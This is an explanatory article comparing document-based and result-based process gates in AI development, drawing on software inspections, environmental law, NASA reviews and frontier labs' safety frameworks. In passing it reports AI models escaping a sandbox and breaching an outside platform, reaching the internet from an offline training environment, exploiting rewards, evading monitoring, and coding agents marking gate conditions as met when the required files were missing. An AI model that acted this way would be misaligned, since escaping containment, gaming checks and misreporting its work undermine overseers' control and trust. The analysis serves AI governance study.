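# Artifact-based and criteria-based gates in AI development

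## What is a process gate, and which steps in AI development does it guard?

A process gate is a decision point that a project may not pass until it meets a stated condition. Software engineers and product managers have used gates for decades, and AI companies now place them between the steps of turning a plan for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) into a product. Some gates open when the project team submits a document, such as a report on the model's risks, while others open when a test result meets a threshold set in advance. Many gates require both.

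Gates now guard earlier steps in AI development as well as release, when outsiders get access to the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the reason: as models become more capable, developing and testing them inside the company also becomes riskier. OpenAI now divides its work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

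### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow because the company published a lot about it while developing it.

Pre-training comes first. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights (the model's internal numbers) to make it better at predicting what comes next. Choices made at this stage affect the model's later behaviour. In the report released with Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how the model's work is graded later in training.

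A model fresh from pre-training does little on its own. The new risk is mostly that somebody could steal the file that now holds its capability. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the people deciding at a gate before pre-training have to rely on forecasts from earlier or smaller models. Developers do sometimes wait at this point. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said that it decided to do so independently of any security incident.

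Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. It rewards the model for completing tasks. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes the main worry, which is that a more capable model may get better at exploiting the reward system and could learn to bypass a safety restriction if doing so raises its score. A more immediate danger is that the model runs code and uses tools during RL, often on the company's own computing clusters. OpenAI had long counted frontier RL runs among its riskiest workloads for this reason, yet before the summer of 2026 it did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools.

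A gate at release would not have caught two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, because both happened during training or testing. In July, a group of OpenAI models in internal testing broke out of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, a model in training got onto the web from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline, and reached another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes both incidents.

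On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its latest evaluations of Astra, a model still in development, could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* reported. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold and did smaller runs first to gather evidence about how the model behaved.

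At internal deployment, the company's employees start to use the model for practical work. The company has to loosen the sandbox, because a model with no access to anything can do little of that work. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November policy post. OpenAI warns that models at this stage may get around security restrictions or send sensitive data to places they should not. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If models do that much of a developer's work, there is also a slower risk that a flaw in one model could get into the tools that train and test the next, even if no outside customer has used the flawed model.

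External release also gives many people with bad intentions access to the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reported that a limited group of organisations in a cybersecurity programme got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. The first release came 27 days after the first public warning.

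These steps differ in how far a developer can undo them. A company can abandon a training run and return to an earlier saved copy of the model, and it can switch off a model hosted on its own machines. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, IT之家 reported. But these measures can't reverse what the model has already done on someone else's system or bring back data that has left the company. There is also no practical way to recall every copy of a model's weights once a thief has copied them or the developer has published them. This is the basic reason to make the decision before the step, when a mistake results in a delay.

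### Thresholds and documents

Four terms come up constantly in discussions of these gates.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The research organisation METR, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Most of these thresholds describe in words what a model could help someone do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. xAI's policy relies more on benchmark scores.

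A capability threshold determines which requirements apply to a model, not whether the model passes. Astra, for example, crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold and still went out to customers without breaching the company's policy. Under that policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that crosses the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that crosses the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Whether a model passes therefore depends on a separate judgement about its safeguards, and the phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation in that judgement.

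A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the topics in the cards for GPT-6.2, a successor to Astra, include whether the model gets around explicit denials, conceals obstacles from users or takes destructive actions. The cards also include unflattering results, such as OpenAI's admission, noted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading one form of monitoring in some tests. Because a system card is usually published on the day of release, it comes too late to be a condition for any earlier step.

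A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risk its models pose and how much its safeguards reduce that risk. Companies use different names for these reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's reports as setting out the safety measures in place, assessing how well they work, and informing the decision to deploy.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used them. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, given how hard it is to be as rigorous about AI models as about aircraft.

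### The parts of a gate

Much of the vocabulary of gates comes from software, and it is older than its use in AI development. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a method that he and his colleagues at IBM had been using on large programs. He divided programming into a series of operations and gave each one exit criteria, conditions that the work had to satisfy before the operation counted as complete. His inspections contain all the parts that a gate needs, and they are much more concrete than most of the gates derived from them.

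Every gate needs a trigger, the event that activates it. For Fagan's code inspection, the trigger was the first clean compilation, when the code is first translated into machine instructions without errors. In AI development, the trigger may be the end of a stage, the start of a training run or a worrying test result. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include some commitment on when or how often the company will run its evaluations.

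A gate also specifies what the team must supply. Fagan's inspectors worked from the design or code itself and had the higher-level specifications to hand. Later practice added conditions for starting a review as well as for finishing one. NASA's software handbook, for example, makes the author responsible for ensuring that the work product meets the inspection's entrance criteria. These criteria stop a team from wasting reviewers' time on half-finished work.

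A gate has a rule for deciding whether work passes. Fagan's rule required the programmer to have correctly fixed every error known at the end of the inspection. He thought a checkpoint without such criteria was "too negotiable to be useful for process control". In a later retrospective, *Reviews and inspections*, he recalled that a single development team could hold many different views about when a piece of work was finished.

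A process gate needs someone to decide whether work can proceed. Fagan gave the job of checking the fixes to a trained moderator, preferably one from an unrelated project. According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In both arrangements, the person who decides works for the organisation that wants the product finished. However, a moderator from an unrelated project has no stake in the particular product, while a chief executive is likely to have one in a flagship model.

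Failing a gate must have a consequence. Under Fagan's rules, the programmer reworked the code, and if the rework touched more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspected everything again. Below 5%, the moderator could choose to check the fixes without the team. The equivalent for an AI model is a halt. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

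The last part is a rule for exceptions. A waiver is a recorded decision to let a project pass although it has not met the gate's condition. Fagan accepted some exceptions but wanted a clear understanding beforehand of which rules could be waived. For example, a manager might waive the rule that testers cover all main paths through a program where repeated tests of one path would logically add nothing except expense. Exceptions can also happen unofficially. Fagan warned that inspections and rework tended to be postponed or skipped under the pressure of immediate work unless managers scheduled time for them.

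Fagan had some evidence that inspections worked. In one sample from a large operating system, they raised coding productivity by 23%, and the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code that had gone through a less formal walk-through. At the insurer Aetna, a program written by two programmers took 46.5 programmer-days of labour, including inspection meetings, compared with the 62 predicted by the firm's estimating software. These samples are small and come from a proponent of the method, who cautioned that they could not represent every situation. Fagan defined an error as anything that caused a malfunction or a departure from the specification, so his inspectors could point to the faulty line. Reviewers of frontier models lack this advantage because there is no comparable specification of what a model must never do in every setting it might meet.

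Robert Cooper did much to popularize the word "gate" with his Stage-Gate model for managing new products, developed in the 1980s. The model divides the path from idea to launch into stages with a gate between each. According to Stage-Gate, the firm that promotes the model, every gate has the same structure. The team brings deliverables, and the gatekeepers measure the project against set criteria and then decide on go, kill, hold or recycle (send the project back for more work). KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide for innovators, gives a simple example of the difference between a deliverable and a criterion. The deliverable might be a forecast of market growth, and the criterion that the forecast rate is at least 6%.

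Cooper's criteria are mostly commercial, such as strategic fit, market attractiveness and financial reward. A company that approves a weak product under his system mainly loses its own money, whereas much of the harm from a badly judged AI release could fall on people outside the company. Cooper complains that even with their own money at stake, many firms that adopted his model hold the gate meetings but hardly ever stop a project once it is under way. *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’* (Gupta, Smits and Weig, 2017), by three McKinsey consultants, similarly reports that the meetings at most organisations do little more than review how mature the product is, with limited attention to any decision, and that people come to regard them as formalities. Cooper and McKinsey both offer remedies for this problem, so "most" is better read as the impression of experienced practitioners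 than as a measured rate.

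## How does asking for a document differ from asking for a result?

An artifact gate opens if a document exists and has the required form. A criteria gate opens if a measurement of the system meets a limit set before the review. The limit may be a maximum, such as the largest acceptable share of dangerous answers, or a minimum, such as the smallest share of attacks that the safeguards must block.

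An artifact-based gate requires a document, so whether a model passes doesn't depend on how safe it is. If two developers each submit a report with every required heading filled in, both of their models pass, even if one is safe and the other is dangerous. A criteria-based gate requires a result, such as staying within a set limit, and a model that meets the limit passes even if nobody has written anything about it.

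A team that fails an artifact gate can fix the problem by writing or revising a document, without changing the model. If it fails a criteria gate, it has to change the system until the measured result meets the limit, or persuade someone to change the measurement or the limit.

An artifact gate can be mistaken for a criteria gate when the required document is full of measurements. For example, a rule that a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities and report the scores before release is an artifact gate, because the developer can meet it by reporting any scores, even terrible ones. It becomes a criteria gate only if the rule also sets a limit above which the scores are too high for release.

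An artifact gate might accept any file that isn't empty, or it might require a discussion of alternatives, a signature and a reply to every outside comment. Either way, it remains an artifact gate as long as someone could check the document's form without finding out whether the system is safe.

Artifact gates have the advantage of working even when there is nothing to measure, such as before pre-training. A document can also cover harms that nobody knows how to quantify.

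### A duty to study harm

US environmental law has both rules that ask for a document and rules that ask for a result, and the Supreme Court has compared the two in one case. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe in detail the expected harm, the harm that the agency could not avoid, and the alternatives.

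The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service prepared an environmental impact statement of almost 150 pages, with 12 appendices, that compared five levels of development. The state's game department estimated the local mule deer herd at more than 30,000 and warned that the resort could cut it by over half. The Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15%. The statement listed ways to limit the damage, but the Service described them as conceptual, and many were left to the county or the state to carry out. The Service then approved a permit for a resort with 16 lifts.

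Local groups sued, and an appeals court held that the Service had to develop the protective measures before granting the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, writing that the Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It held that an agency must discuss such measures in enough detail for a fair evaluation of the harm, but does not have to adopt them. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose every deer in the herd.

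In a footnote, the Court contrasted this with the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardize the survival of an endangered or threatened species. An agency can't satisfy that duty just by documenting the harm its actions would do to a species.

But the stronger law covers much less. The Forest Service concluded that the resort would affect no endangered or threatened species, so the limit gave the deer no protection. The impact statement covered 75 species, air quality, water, traffic and land use. Lawmakers who want a binding limit have to specify what it applies to, and they will usually leave something out. A duty to study can extend to almost anything because it does little to determine what happens afterward.

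The Court thought the impact statement procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". Officials who have to study the harm learn about it before they have committed money, and publication gives outsiders a chance to object. At Sandy Butte, most of the expected damage would have come from private building around the resort, so the statement also gave the local authorities time to prepare. This account is plausible, but the Court gave no figures on how often a statement changes a project.

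The form requirement also had some effect. The magistrate who first heard the case said that a mere list of protective measures would generally not be enough. He found that this statement contained more than a list, though "not much more", and accepted it. An agency with a less detailed document could have lost, and would then have had to write a better one, but would have had no duty to build a smaller resort.

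### Documents that have to prove something

Many gates combine the two rules. The team submits a document *d* meant to show that the system meets a criterion, and the gate opens if a reviewer accepts that *d* shows *m* to be within *L*.

The condition of the system now matters, but only through whether the authors describe it accurately and whether the reviewer can tell. If the reviewer never rejects anything, the gate works as an artifact gate, whatever the official rule is. If the reviewer repeats the measurement independently, the gate is close to a pure criteria gate.

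The software engineer Barry Boehm argued for years that large engineering projects should move in this direction. *Critical Success Factors for Milestone Review Risk Identification* (Boehm and Lane, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of project review by what triggers them and what the project has to bring.

A schedule-based review takes place on the date in the contract, "whether we have a design or not", while an event-based review takes place when the design is finished. Boehm and Lane also called event-based reviews "artifact-driven" and mocked them as "Death by PowerPoint and UML" (UML is a standard notation for software diagrams). They objected that people can sit through a very large presentation of a finished design without learning whether it would work, so the project goes ahead with many of its risks unresolved.

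In an evidence-based review, the developer has to supply evidence that a system built to the proposed design would meet its requirements within the planned budget and schedule. The evidence can come from prototypes, benchmarks, simulations or early working versions. Independent experts then check how realistic the assumptions are and whether the tests cover abnormal as well as normal conditions. The reviewers have to treat any shortfall in the evidence as a risk.

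Boehm and Lane described a system that was required to respond within one second. The original architecture could not do this, and the project lost 15 months reworking it. They argued that benchmarking and analysis would have shown early that one second needed an expensive custom design, and that a prototype would have shown that four seconds was acceptable 90% of the time. A complete, well-formatted specification containing the one-second requirement would have passed an event-based review.

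Boehm and Lane also listed statements that project teams offer in place of evidence. One is that the engineers are very creative and will find a solution. Another is that a supplier has promised a security-certified version by the time the project needs it. To test the first, Boehm and Lane would have the engineers build a prototype and try it on some normal and abnormal scenarios. To test the second, they would run a small security evaluation of the current product and look up how often the supplier had obtained certification on time. A document could contain either statement and still have every required section, so its form reveals little about whether its claims are supported.

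The format may even make the problem worse. US defence contracts use standard templates, called data item descriptions, to specify what a document must contain. In *A Data Item Description for System Feasibility Evidence*, Boehm, Lane and colleagues (2012) complained that the templates for conventional reviews concentrated on specifications and on tracing each requirement through the design. Evidence that the design was feasible was optional and often missing. It had no template, and the easiest course was to fill in the existing ones, so they proposed a template for feasibility evidence.

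Boehm and Lane's model of a review before full development is an example of the mixed rule. The review can take place only if the project has passed the previous review and has its documents ready. To pass, the project needs independently validated evidence of feasibility, a plan to deal with each shortfall, an action plan for every open issue, and the agreement of the main stakeholders, who must also commit to supporting the next phase. The stakeholders can send the project on, keep it in its current phase for more work, or end it.

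These recommendations come from people promoting a method. Boehm and Lane claimed a high return on high-risk projects and acknowledged that evidence-based reviews take more engineering effort at the start. They also criticized the alternatives rather harshly. SEBoK's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, credits schedule-based reviews with early and frequent feedback, and event-based reviews with more complete information. A fixed date can be useful if the meeting is meant to find problems and nobody treats attendance as permission to proceed.

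In its systems engineering rules, NASA (2023) splits the mixed rule into two lists for each major review in a project's life, entrance criteria and success criteria. Entrance criteria are the minimum that a project should have accomplished before the review, and success criteria are the standard that the board judges the project against. *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, a page in NASA's software handbook, calls the second list exit criteria.

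NASA calls its reviews event-based, meaning that a review happens when the project meets the entrance criteria rather than on a calendar date. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, guidance from the US military's acquisition school, uses "event driven" in the same sense. Boehm and Lane use "event-based" differently, for a kind of review they disliked. A project that met only NASA's entrance criteria would be in much the same position as one at that kind of review, but NASA's success criteria add a second test.

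The products that NASA requires change as a project advances. At the preliminary design review, the team must bring a preliminary design and plans for integrating and testing the system. At the flight readiness review, it must bring the test results and a final certification for flight. Early reviews rely on plans because there is no spacecraft to test yet. NASA also cautions that a "baselined" document, one whose changes need formal approval, is not necessarily mature.

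A project can fall short of the success criteria without failing the review. NASA counts a review as complete once there is, among other things, an agreed plan to address the shortfall. Boehm and Lane's model makes the same allowance. This is practical, since halting a space mission over every minor defect would be wasteful, but it means a document can take the place of a missing result. If reviewers accept a plan for every failed criterion, the gate ends up requiring plans instead of results.

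NASA has two protections against this. The agreement must include the relevant technical authority, a line of engineers and safety specialists whose funding does not come from the project. A designated official also decides separately, at a "key decision point", whether the project may enter its next phase. However, the project's own technical team helps to write the criteria for each review, and NASA expects projects to adapt them to their size and needs. Judging how far a project has met its criteria takes further guidance, such as the sample factors in an appendix to a review standard from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

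### A separate process as the witness

*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes an eight-phase method for building programs with an AI coding agent. The method distinguishes documents from results more sharply, because software enforces the distinction. A program outside the model controls the move from each phase to the next, so the agent can request to advance but can't approve its own request.

In the first versions, the agent marked each condition as met, and the controlling program checked only the marks. One phase called for a coverage matrix, a table recording which parts of a design had received which kinds of criticism, but the rule did not require the file to exist. When Moreira went back through earlier projects, almost none contained the table, although the agents had marked the condition as met throughout.

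Moreira then introduced two stricter kinds of condition. An "artifact criterion" names a file that must exist and contain more than trivial content. A "witness criterion" requires a separate process to have observed an event. For example, a monitoring tool must have recorded a successful test run during that phase, whereas previously the agent could just declare that the program's tests had passed.

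These correspond closely to the two pass rules. For the witness criterion, *m* is the outcome of the test run and *L* is that every test passes. The criterion also bars the party trying to pass the gate from reporting the measurement. Moreira acknowledges that the artifact criterion establishes the presence of a file but "never quality". A matrix with the right shape but the wrong content passes, so the method leaves a person to judge quality.

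The witness criterion had a different problem. In a trial of twelve small software projects, it blocked four whose tests had passed. Moreira identified several causes. One test tool worded its success message in an order the monitor did not recognise. In another case, a setting had suppressed the summary the monitor needed. Sometimes the monitor never ran, and Moreira could not determine why. The design made such errors likely, because the monitor interpreted printed text instead of using the numerical code that a program returns on finishing. It also treated a run it had not detected the same as a failed run.

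Checking that a file exists is easy, so an artifact gate seldom blocks a team that has written the file. A criteria gate depends on a measuring instrument, and a faulty instrument can block good work. Moreira recommends that a gate report what it observed, so that people can tell a justified refusal from a malfunction.

A correctly recorded pass may also carry little information. In one of the projects, the agent wrote a safety check that could never be triggered because of the sizes chosen for two related settings, yet all 62 tests passed. Mutation testing, which involves deliberately breaking the program to see whether any test fails, revealed the fault. Turning the check off made only two tests fail, while another deliberate fault made 14 fail.

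The four-out-of-twelve result comes from a small sample from the author's own tool, and it probably reflects that version of the monitor more than witness criteria in general. Moreira ran no comparison projects without the method and claims only that people can apply it, not that it produces better software.

### What each gate lets through

This example uses illustrative numbers to compare the gates by their effects. Suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, of which 200 are unsafe, meaning they would cause serious harm if they went ahead. Nobody at the gate knows which runs are unsafe.

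The first gate requires a risk report. Almost every team can write one, so 98% of the safe runs and 95% of the unsafe runs pass. The second gate requires a test score within a limit. The test is imperfect but informative, and 90% of the safe runs and 30% of the unsafe runs pass. The third gate also requires a test score within a limit, but the test is unrelated to the danger, so 90% of each group pass. The fourth gate requires a report, like the first, but writing it leads some teams to find and fix faults, and only 12% of the runs are unsafe by the time they reach the gate.

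| Gate | Unsafe runs on arrival | Safe runs passed | Unsafe runs passed | Unsafe share of passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact gate | 200 | 784 | 190 | 19.5% |
| Criteria gate, informative test | 200 | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Criteria gate, uninformative test | 200 | 720 | 180 | 20% |
| Artifact gate, faults fixed while writing | 120 | 862 | 114 | 11.7% |

The last column shows the unsafe share among passed runs. It equals *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*s*), where *p* is the unsafe share on arrival, *u* is the share of unsafe runs that pass and *s* is the share of safe runs that pass. Equivalently, the odds that a passed run is unsafe are the odds on arrival multiplied by *u*/*s*. When 20% of runs are unsafe on arrival, the odds on arrival are 1 to 4. For the informative test, *u*/*s* is 30/90, or one third, so the odds become 1 to 12, which is an unsafe share of 7.7%.

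A gate can therefore lower the unsafe share by selection, and how well it selects depends entirely on the ratio *u*/*s*. Making a gate stricter without changing that ratio doesn't improve selection. The uninformative test rejects 100 runs, but the unsafe share stays at 20%. It stops 20 unsafe runs, about as many as cancelling a tenth of all runs at random would. The plain artifact gate, with a ratio of about 0.97, hardly selects either.

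The informative test stops 130 more unsafe runs than the artifact gate, but it also stops more safe runs, 80 compared with 16. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe run would do compared with delaying a safe one, which these counts don't measure.

The other way a gate can work is by preparation, meaning that people do the work differently because they know the gate is coming. In the last row of the table, the gate is as lax as in the first, but the unsafe share fell from 20% to 12% before anyone submitted a report. The gate then removed only another 0.3 percentage points. The Supreme Court expected this effect from environmental impact statements. The effect is also part of the case for Boehm's evidence-based reviews, since a team that has to build a prototype for the reviewers may discover for itself that the design is too slow.

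Preparation can be as valuable as selection, but in this example its effect would have to be very strong. The artifact gate would match the informative test's 7.7% only if writing the report cut the unsafe share on arrival to about 7.9%. The two effects can also combine: if 12% of runs were unsafe on arrival and all runs then took the informative test, about 4.3% of those that passed would be unsafe. A criteria gate can also lead to preparation, because teams fix faults to pass, though they may also learn to satisfy the test without making their runs any safer.

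A gate that does neither is a formality. The plain artifact gate in the first row is very nearly one. The uninformative test is also a formality in its effect on the mix of runs, even though it produces exact scores and regularly turns teams away. A gate that requires a result can therefore still be a formality if the result has nothing to do with the danger. Requiring a document can be useful if people do better work in order to write it.

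Pass rates are a poor guide to whether writing the report prevents unsafe runs. The artifact gate passes 97.4% of runs when the report changes nothing and 97.6% when writing it prevents 80 unsafe runs, so an outsider who knew only that the gate rejects about one run in forty could not tell which case applied. Evidence of preparation has to come from the work itself, such as a record of faults that a team found and fixed while writing, or from a comparison with similar teams that faced no gate.

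## What do AI companies and laws require before each risky step?

In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that AI companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with deploying finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Those policies still contain the most detailed rules, while the rules for internal use and training are newer and vaguer. Most of these newer rules are voluntary, so a company can change them on its own.

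### Before external release

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework. Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. The framework applies only to risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

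OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

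Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. The group also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

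The Safeguards Report is a mixed gate, in which the developer must use a document to persuade a reviewer that the system meets a criterion. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". These thresholds are the closest thing in the framework to acceptance criteria, but OpenAI picks them for each release and warns that the examples in the framework's appendix aren't a definitive checklist. Outsiders can't tell from the framework how often a safeguard may fail before OpenAI must hold back a model.

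Under OpenAI's framework, a new model goes through the whole process only when it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't cover. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Reusing a report saves a lot of work when the new model is only slightly better than the old one, but it makes deciding whether the report still fits almost as important as the report itself. The Safety Advisory Group makes that decision in unclear cases.

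The framework also includes a kind of waiver. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, because holding back would then do less to reduce the overall risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. That last condition offers little protection if the competitor has hardly any safeguards, so safety depends mostly on OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk.

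In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the older framework's. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not full categories in the older framework.

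This second framework has a clear pass rule. If the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards to reduce the risk enough. If the residual risk is acceptable, the company writes a justification, which must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because it gives later reviewers something specific to look for.

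OpenAI does not define "acceptable" with a number, however. It sorts cyber, biological and loss-of-control capabilities into three tiers, which describe in words what a model can do. The top cyber tier, for example, uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not yet worked out tiers for harmful manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing before it. OpenAI says it includes safety margins and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This caution affects which safeguards a model needs, but does not set a limit on the risk that may remain once they are in place.

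Anthropic asks more broadly whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, it publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports, with some sensitive details redacted, and aims to have credible outside parties review them. Weighing risks against benefits sets no fixed limit on risk, because a company can accept a larger risk if it expects a larger benefit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the rewrite dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A bad Risk Report therefore doesn't automatically stop training or deployment, though Anthropic's leaders could still decide to stop because of one.

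The other large American developers also published frameworks in 2025. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company externally launches a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would not release a High-risk model and would stop developing a Critical one. Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. xAI came closest to a pure criteria gate by making deployment conditional on test results staying within numerical limits. All these frameworks predate the summer 2026 incidents that led OpenAI to tighten its rules for training, so they are better evidence of how the companies designed their gates than of what they do now.

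### Before internal deployment

OpenAI's requirements for internal use depend on the type of capability. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A team can meet this requirement by arguing that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would catch harmful behavior, or that it lacks the access to do harm. A model at the High level for biology needs safeguards against misuse only before outsiders can use it. This is reasonable if the main danger is a malicious customer.

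The rule for self-improvement is harder to defend. OpenAI sets the High level at a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Such a model would have most of its effect inside the company, yet at this level the framework specifically requires only security controls, which protect the model from theft and tampering. If the model can also carry out long sequences of actions without direction, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response. That would require a document about the danger, but the framework gives no figure for how well the safeguards must work.

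In practice, OpenAI has added to these rules. Besides the safety review between stages, its November 2026 post calls for testing a model's alignment and monitoring it closely during internal deployment, according to the post's headings. The company's legal framework is narrower and applies to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

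Anthropic has begun assessing the risks of using new models internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It is also working with outside evaluators who have access inside the company. It plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research to improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Anthropic presents its new voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

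A waiting period ends after a set time, whatever anyone has written or measured, so it is neither an artifact gate nor a criteria gate. A two-week wait could still give staff and evaluators a chance to notice a problem before the model helps build its successor. But a wait alone doesn't require anyone to look for problems, or to extend the delay if they find one.

### Before starting or continuing training

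OpenAI mostly applies its Preparedness Framework to models that are nearly ready for deployment. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in training, the company will choose a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and apply the framework to that.

The strictest rule applies at the Critical level, where OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requires only a specification, so OpenAI could end the halt by writing a good enough document. But another passage in the framework requires the safeguards themselves to sufficiently minimize the risk during development. Anyone applying the rule should read the two passages together, because a specification gives no protection until the company carries it out.

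OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement shows how hard it can be to choose a criterion for training. A model can reach it by speeding up AI research so much that, for several months, a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, which might take just four weeks at that rate. This criterion is fairly precise, but OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator". By the time anyone could measure several months of such progress, the company might already have trained a few more generations. The alternative criterion, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but is much less precise.

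In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. After the company's warning about Astra in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in late 2023, obsolete for models that could hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had new requirements for safe development that varied with the level of risk. A company can quickly adapt such rules to a new danger, but they are hard for outsiders to check if only the company knows which requirements apply to which run.

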